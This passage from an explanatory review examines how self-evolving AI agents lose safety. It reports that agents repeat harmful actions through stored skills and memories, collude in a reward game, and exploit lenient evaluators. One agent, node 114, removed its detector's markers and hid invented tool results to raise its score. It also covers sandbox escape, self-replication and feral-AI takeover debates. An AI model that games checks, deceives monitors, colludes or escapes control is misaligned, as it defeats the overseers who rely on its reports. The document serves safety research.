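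In a further experiment, agents also learned from 50 harmful tasks. Saving memories of refusing these tasks largely prevented the rise in attack success, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Safety got worse when the saved memories were of carrying out the harmful tasks.

### Unsafe skills in later sessions

An agent can also cause harm when a later user asks for something harmless. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to add a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, a user in another session asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

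The researchers wiped everything except saved skills after each task to isolate the skills' effect. Each of 25 episodes alternated nine malicious tasks with nine related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for creating skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7.

An unsafe skill causes harm in the new session only if an agent writes it, retrieves it later and follows it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm in the new session. Counting unsafe skills therefore overstates the immediate danger, although a skill that one agent never retrieves could still cause harm if another agent inherits it.

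When Mao's team replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from an average of 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. This doesn't contradict Zhao's finding that harmless experience made agents more likely to obey harmful requests, because Mao's new sessions contained no such requests.

A few malicious tasks were enough to plant an unsafe skill. In two combinations the researchers examined more closely, harm averaged 16.0 per cent with no malicious tasks, 35.3 per cent after three and 41.3 per cent after nine. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.5 per cent above, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact levels. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates made little difference, because the unsafe step stayed in the skill as the agent revised the rest.

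Mao and colleagues also built SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe passages from new skills and retires skills linked to later harm. They tested it on one agent, OpenClaw, with two of the skill-writing methods. The table gives percentages of the new session's tasks.

| Method | Caused harm | Harmless task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only usefulness | 8.0 | 72.0 |
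| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve with extra checks on usefulness | 5.3 | 52.0 |

Most of the reduction in harm didn't require safety information. Managing skills by usefulness alone reduced harm by 13.3 points, and SafeEvolve reduced it by another 4.0 points but completed far fewer tasks. One explanation is that many unsafe skills were also poor ones. The remaining harm is harder to remove because useful skills can contain unsafe steps.

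### The alignment tipping process

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), Han, Xiong and colleagues propose that an agent can shift from following the rules it learned in training to doing whatever has recently earned it rewards. Their agents' weights stay fixed, but the prompts include a record of earlier choices and rewards.

In one experiment, agents could solve mathematics problems directly, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool's extra 0.5-unit deduction is therefore worthwhile on an easy problem only if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, the threshold is 10 points. An agent that learns to skip the tool on easy problems may be right to do so, but it can lose reward if it also skips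 the tool on hard ones.

The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with two versions trained to use the tool appropriately, one with GRPO and the other with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They tested each model on hard problems after showing it between zero and five easy ones.

| Model | Tool use: no easy problems (%) | After five (%) | Accuracy: no easy problems (%) | After five (%) |
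|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

The trained versions started more accurate than the original model but ended slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that a few experiences can undo a trained habit, but "tipping" is a doubtful description because the GRPO version's tool use did not collapse suddenly. It fell most after the first easy problem, then by smaller amounts. Using a calculator-like tool is a performance habit, so its loss is only an analogy for losing a safety constraint.

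A second experiment does have a tipping point, because collusion succeeds only if enough of the eight agents join. Success multiplies a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure by 0.8, while the others' capital stays the same. Colluding therefore raises an agent's expected capital whenever success is more likely than not, and seeing one success can change an agent's estimate of those odds. With a threshold of four, training against collusion lowered the collusion rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 with DPO and 35.7 with GRPO. But in one run with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

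When collusion required six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the collusion rate fell, often to almost zero. Experience can restore good behaviour as well as erode it, depending on what the environment rewards. The game's payoffs also set the threshold for successful collusion, so the result is weak evidence of when real agents would turn to collusion.

In a third experiment, Han and colleagues gave groups of agents opposing roles in a negotiation. Over six rounds, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly acted against their assigned roles, but a DPO-trained Qwen3-4B rarely did. The researchers' conclusion that current training methods offer limited protection fits the first two experiments better than this one.

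### The Evolutionary Safety framework

These studies measure different kinds of loss, so their figures are hard to compare. In their September 2026 survey, Gong and colleagues propose a common framework called Evolutionary Safety, which they define as the study of how AI systems preserve, weaken or restore safety properties as they retain and build on the results of their own improvement. A single unsafe answer falls outside this definition unless it affects later versions or updates.

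They describe six manifestations, which can overlap and don't follow a fixed order. Several match the cases above.

| Manifestation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | The agent's priorities move away from its intended goals | A service agent gives refunds to earn high ratings |
| Error accumulation and amplification | Later updates build on earlier mistakes | A false summary becomes a skill that appears to work |
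| Experience contamination | False, biased or hostile information enters stored experience | A malicious user's script becomes the team standard |
| Safety-property erosion | A constraint weakens as performance improves | An agent refuses fewer harmful requests after learning from coding tasks |
| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The criteria change, or a biased evaluator keeps favouring unsafe updates | A judge becomes more lenient towards the agent's own outputs |
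| Risk inheritance and propagation | Unsafe behaviour reaches derived tools, successors or other agents | A model learns to skip a permission check from workflow data |

Gong's team recommend assessing safety separately for states, updates, trajectories and lineages. A state is one version of the system, so testing it gives a baseline. For an update, they compare consecutive versions:

Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J\*, E\*) − r(Sₜ; J\*, E\*)

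Here r is the measured risk of a version S, and the evaluator J\* and environment E\* are the same for both versions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for choosing updates may also have changed.

Tracking safety across many updates can reveal gradual decline, delayed failures and temporary damage. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes an agent that updates itself for ten generations, with each accepted candidate becoming the next program. Under the original acceptance policy, safety degraded at some point in 30.39 per cent of runs, but only 7.76 per cent of runs ended in a degraded state. Checking only the final versions would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the affected runs.

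A lineage includes everything derived from a version, such as skills, training data and successor models. To check whether harm has been passed on, Gong and colleagues suggest introducing a controlled unsafe experience, letting the system update, deleting the original experience and testing what remains. A matched copy with updating switched off helps separate the effect of the updates from other causes. They did not run this protocol in their survey, though Mao's new sessions are a partial version of it for skills.

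### Which results carry over to evolutionary search

Most of these agents accumulate experience or train further without being selected from competing variants. In Price equation terms, the experiments mainly concern changes during transmission.

Among Shao's experiments, AFlow is the closest to evolutionary search, because it generates alternative workflows and builds on those that perform well. Its loss of refusals is direct evidence that selecting on performance can reduce safety, although the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task. *DoppelVet* also applies fairly directly, since its loop searches along a single lineage and uses a gate to decide which updates to accept. Under the original policy, 47.41 per cent of runs accepted at least one harmful change. The paper's gate lowered this to 0.86 per cent while accepting 89.58 per cent of the safe updates.

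The memory and skill results apply to evolutionary search if variants inherit those memories and skills. A child with SE-Agent's saved strategies would presumably refuse fewer requests for harmful code, just as its parent did. The experiments don't show whether such children would become more common, because that depends on how the strategies affect fitness. The Absolute Zero results concern gradient training, so they are only an analogy for searches that mutate weights at random. The collusion game is also an analogy, since its agents copy successful behaviour but don't reproduce.

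How safe a system is at the start may also matter. AgentBreeder and Harmony Harness produced slightly safer scaffolds even when they selected only on performance, but both began with plenty of room to become safer. SE-Agent had little room to improve because it already refused almost every harmful request at the start.

To measure selection's contribution in a particular search, Gong and colleagues offer a formula with the same form as the Price equation's selection term:

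selection-induced risk shift = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share of the proposals and pₖ is its share after selection. If an agent proposes two updates equally often, with harmful-action rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the average risk of its proposals is 20 per cent. If the evaluator always picks the riskier one, selection adds 10 percentage points. Calculating the effect of selection requires safety tests on rejected candidates as well as accepted ones, so it can't be done if the search deletes rejected candidates without testing them.

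## What evolution may not change, and who selects

If a search can edit its own evaluator or safety checks, a good result proves little, so engineers have to decide which parts of the system the search can't change.

A coding agent's code might contain a check that stops it from deleting files outside its workspace. In an evolutionary search, this check is an inherited trait like any other, even if the engineers think of it as a rule. Edits can weaken it, children inherit their parent's version, and an agent with a weaker version may solve more tasks.

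Moving the check into a separate process that the agent can't edit protects it from mutation, but variants can still evade it. If the check blocks only the delete command, a variant that overwrites files with empty content may complete more tasks and produce more offspring.

### Fixed and editable parts

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and its successors differ mainly in how much they leave fixed. Hyperagents made DGM's fixed diagnosis step editable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the evaluators evolve.

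| Part | DGM | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's prompts, tools and control flow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one test | Fixed |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Evolves, but changes only at checkpoints |
| What anchors the evaluator | Tests from coding benchmarks | Coding tests, human decisions and grades, a robot simulator | Human or objective labels that test the evaluators |

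An appendix to the Hyperagents paper sets out in full what the meta agent may and may not change. It may change prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling, and the number and order of calls to the language model. The evaluator, the task data, the language model and the number of iterations stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues give safety as one reason, along with preventing agents from gaming the evaluation and keeping runs comparable. They would like later systems to edit more of themselves, eventually including their hardware.

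Some useful safeguards have appeared inside the editable part. In one case, a hyperagent that judged papers was accepting 99 per cent of them and getting 49 per cent of its decisions right. The meta agent had written a check for lopsided answers, and after it corrected the fault, accuracy rose to 63 per cent. But a later edit could delete that check, so engineers who want to rely on it should copy it into the fixed part.

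### An evolved rule for choosing parents

Zhang's team also ran a preliminary test in which hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random. Each score below is the average of results on paper decisions and robot rewards, over five runs of each method.

| Rule for choosing parents | Score of best agents |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then evolved | 0.491 |
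| Written by the researchers | 0.532 |

The starting agent scored 0.030. None of the differences between the three rules was statistically significant, so the test gives little reason to abandon the handwritten rule.

In every run, the meta agent soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard formula that favours neglected agents:

normalised score + k·√(ln(C + 1)/(c + 1))

Here c is the number of children the agent has, C is the total number of children in the archive, and k sets the size of the bonus. If k is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.8 and has nine children gets a total of 1.04. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets 1.26, so the search would pick the second agent.

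The design has a weakness that doesn't show in the scores. One lineage could take over the run without scoring well, because the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents in each iteration. An agent whose rule always picked the newest agent would pick itself, and its child would inherit the rule and do the same, unless a later edit changed the rule. The rules that Zhang's team describe were more sensible, though a typical one included a bonus for recent agents. A fixed limit on how often one lineage can supply the parents would prevent a takeover.

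### Evaluators that evolve

The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from a hypothesis by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. It divides the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, a frozen evaluator grades the task agents that depend on it, while the search evolves possible replacements.
2. The system scores each possible replacement on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. For paper reviewers, these are past decisions to accept or reject papers. For proof graders, they are human grades of olympiad solutions.
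3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the highest anchor score takes over. The current one wins ties.
4. The outer loop erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because marks from a lenient judge and a strict one aren't comparable.

The anchor score is deliberately cautious, using a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures). At the 5th percentile, an evaluator with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.53 and one with 70 out of 100 scores about 0.62, so the second would win.

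Erasure removes the marks an agent gained by exploiting the old evaluator, but the agent stays in the archive as a possible parent. Epochs also get longer as the run goes on, which limits the work of marking old agents again. A flawed evaluator adopted late in the run therefore has the most time to do damage.

In coding, where tests already exist, Iacob's team added an evolving code reviewer as a second source of scores. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The best coder solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a search with fixed evaluators. Every score they report for evolved coders on this benchmark is a multiple of 1/28, so the gap may be as small as two tasks.

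In proof writing, there is no automatic test of a new proof, so the search has to rely on a grader that evolves alongside the prover. A panel of three graders, including the evolved one, gave the best evolved prover 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed prover 4.07. Without the evolved grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the evolved prover's apparent lead depended on that grader.

The anchor tests an evaluator on old examples, but the agents keep producing new kinds of work. In paper writing, a reviewer produced by the search with fixed evaluators accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen system collected the machine-written papers that each reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human-written papers and 29 to 31 per cent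 of machine-written ones.

Iacob and colleagues describe this reviewer as equally stringent on both sets of papers. That is true only if the two sets are equally good, which no human reviewer had checked. In the human decisions used for comparison, half of the papers were accepted, and the reviewer agreed with 80 per cent of those decisions. These figures imply that it had become strict in general, rejecting about 19 of every 50 papers that people had accepted and accepting only about 1 of every 50 that people had rejected.

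Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator's blind spots may grow if developers revise it using outputs it selected. The Red Queen system uses such outputs as examples to reject, which should make the evaluator less likely to be lenient but can make it too harsh. Asking people to label a sample of new outputs in each epoch would help with both problems.

Code shared by the coder and the reviewer is another concern. In the DeepSWE run, 83 per cent of accepted code edits changed such code. One of these edits can improve both, but a faulty one could give an agent and its future judge the same blind spot.

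### Safeguards outside the search

A sandbox limits what a variant can reach while it runs. Hyperagents run in containers with a restricted workspace and no general internet access, though they can install software from a mirror of common packages. Openings like this are often necessary, but each one could let a variant escape. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems, so developers can't assume that isolation will hold. Sandboxing also can't expose a variant that behaves well in the sandbox but badly after deployment.

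Limits on time, memory and computing stop endless loops, runaway spending and mass copying, but not harmful actions that use few resources, such as deleting a database with one command.

Held-out evaluators can reveal that a variant has adapted to the tests used for selection. Iacob's team used three sets of examples: one whose results the meta agent could read, one for selection and evaluator replacement, and one kept out of the search entirely. If a variant does much better on the selection set than on the final one, its selection score is inflated. An exploit that works equally well on both sets produces no such difference, so held-out tests need a different measure of success as well as different examples.

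Lineage records help engineers find the cause of a problem. Zhang's team logs every prompt, tool call, output, code change and result from their hyperagents. In DGM, such a record showed that node 114 had removed the markers that its detector needed. The outer loop has to write the record, because hyperagents can edit their own logging.

Rollback returns the system to an earlier version, but it cannot undo what an agent did outside the archive. If 32 edits separate a safe ancestor from a faulty agent, an engineer can find the edit responsible in five tests by repeatedly testing the version midway through the remaining edits, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. The engineer then has to retire that version's descendants, along with any skills or training data they produced. The Red Queen Gödel Machine already labels each score with the evaluators that influenced it, and similar labels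 on skills and data would show what to remove.

Human reviewers can notice harm that nobody wrote a test for, but they are slow. At ten minutes per edit, one person could review DGM's 80 iterations in about two working days. The 100,000 programs that AlphaEvolve allows in one experiment would take about eight years. It is more realistic to review only the edits that led to the winning program, which would mean 15 edits for AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

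Another safeguard is a component that can halt the rest of the system and that the agents can't modify. If this component relies on logs that agents write, an agent can evade it as node 114 evaded its detector. It would be more reliable if it measured network traffic, file changes and spending from outside. It could then stop a run before anyone understood the problem, but only if the harm showed up in those measurements. If it halts single variants instead of the whole run, selection will favour variants that don't trigger it.

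### Breeders and ecosystems

These safeguards work best while people control which variants reproduce. In a 2026 PNAS paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that this control could weaken. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

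Tierra is a digital ecosystem in this sense, although researchers keep it inside a sandbox. Its small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

The PNAS paper places DGM closer to an ecosystem than to ordinary AI development. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees, pointing out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right about DGM, but the distinction is less clear for its successors. Hyperagents briefly took over choosing parents, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its own judges, although people still supplied the tasks and the anchor in both.

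### Does competition select for selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection can act on AI systems without any of them escaping, because the systems vary, companies compete, and developers build on the systems that succeed. He expects this competition to favour selfish traits, which help a system gain influence or spread at the expense of people.

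The weakest premise is that success in the market requires such traits. Boudry replies that companies, regulators and customers all press developers to make AI obedient and helpful, so the systems that spread should be the least selfish. This is a good answer for behaviour that buyers can see, but selection can still favour behaviour that only looks helpful, as it favoured GenProg patches that passed their tests by deleting features. Those patches support a narrower claim than Hendrycks's because they show selection for a high score, not for anything like a drive to spread.

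Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* compares the evolution of AI to the domestication of animals. Dogs became friendlier because people controlled their breeding and preferred friendly dogs. On this view, evolution makes AI selfish only if selection is blind, meaning that AI systems reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI that "went feral" in this way could be a grave danger.

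Their analogy depends on breeders keeping control as the animals change. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the PNAS paper, argues that AI differs because developers breed it for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect how well they could control them.

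Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That shows intelligence alone doesn't make a program try to escape. But the example is weak evidence about coding agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a command line can delete files, copy itself or change its own tests.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that evaluators of complex AI will have to judge outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders selected on outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Their success shows that selecting on outward traits can work, but not that it catches rare failures, which a few hundred tests can easily miss.

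They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, since deception doesn't affect its chances of being copied. For deception to evolve, he says, it would have to be heritable and help deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations. In an evolutionary search, deception can be heritable and give an agent an advantage. Node 114's edit hid invented tool results and raised its score, and so its chance of becoming a parent, and its children would inherit the edit. This shows that a false appearance can help an agent get selected in a breeder scenario, though one edit doesn't show that the advantage would last over many generations.

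A last objection is that AI systems have many different breeders. Thousands of users can copy and modify openly available models for their own purposes. Boudry compares this to medieval farmers, who produced many different crops without any central plan, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will become selfish. This argument works only where preferences differ. If most users reward the same thing, such as finishing a task without asking questions, their separate choices will push AI in the same direction.

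### If AI systems reproduced on their own

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines to make copies. They acknowledge that this isn't yet a result of evolution. To evolve, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive long enough to copy themselves again.

The institute warns in its announcement that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, for example, stopped replicating only during his tests. But imperfect control can still be enough to shrink an escaped population. Suppose each escaped copy makes three more unless defenders delete it first, and they delete 70 per cent in time. Each copy then leaves 0.9 successors on average, so the population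 shrinks, with about ten copies in total for every one that originally escaped.

Suppose one copy in 1,000 is a variant that defenders delete in time in only 60 per cent of cases. It leaves 1.2 successors on average, so it can spread. A single escaped copy has at most a 1 per cent chance of producing such a variant before its line dies out, while 1,000 escaped copies would produce about ten variants. The risk of spread therefore depends heavily on how many copies escape before defenders respond.

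Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He notes as an exception that early humans wiped out several species of large animals, which is awkward for his argument. He thinks benign AI would prevent a similar outcome by helping people hunt down feral AI. That requires the benign systems to stay reliable and about as capable as the feral ones.

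Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The PNAS team want reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. They appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Boudry objects that this principle ignores the harm caution itself can do, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

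A rule would also need to define which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to govern the line between breeding and an ecosystem. They propose assessing both a model's abilities and how far the whole system around it could evolve. For the systems in the table, this would mean recording who can change the evaluator, who chooses the parents and whether a variant can copy itself without permission.

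### Who approves a change in 2026

Developers of the 2026 systems still choose the goals, tasks, anchors and budgets, but they no longer approve each change during a run. A new hyperagent enters the archive automatically if it passes a basic validity check, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator whenever a challenger has a higher anchor score. People decide whether to use AlphaEvolve's results.

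Gong and colleagues use the term "loop closure" for how much of this process a system carries out without outside intervention. They treat it as separate from how much of itself the system can change. A team could therefore let a search edit almost all of an agent's code and still require a person to approve each new version before it runs outside the sandbox.
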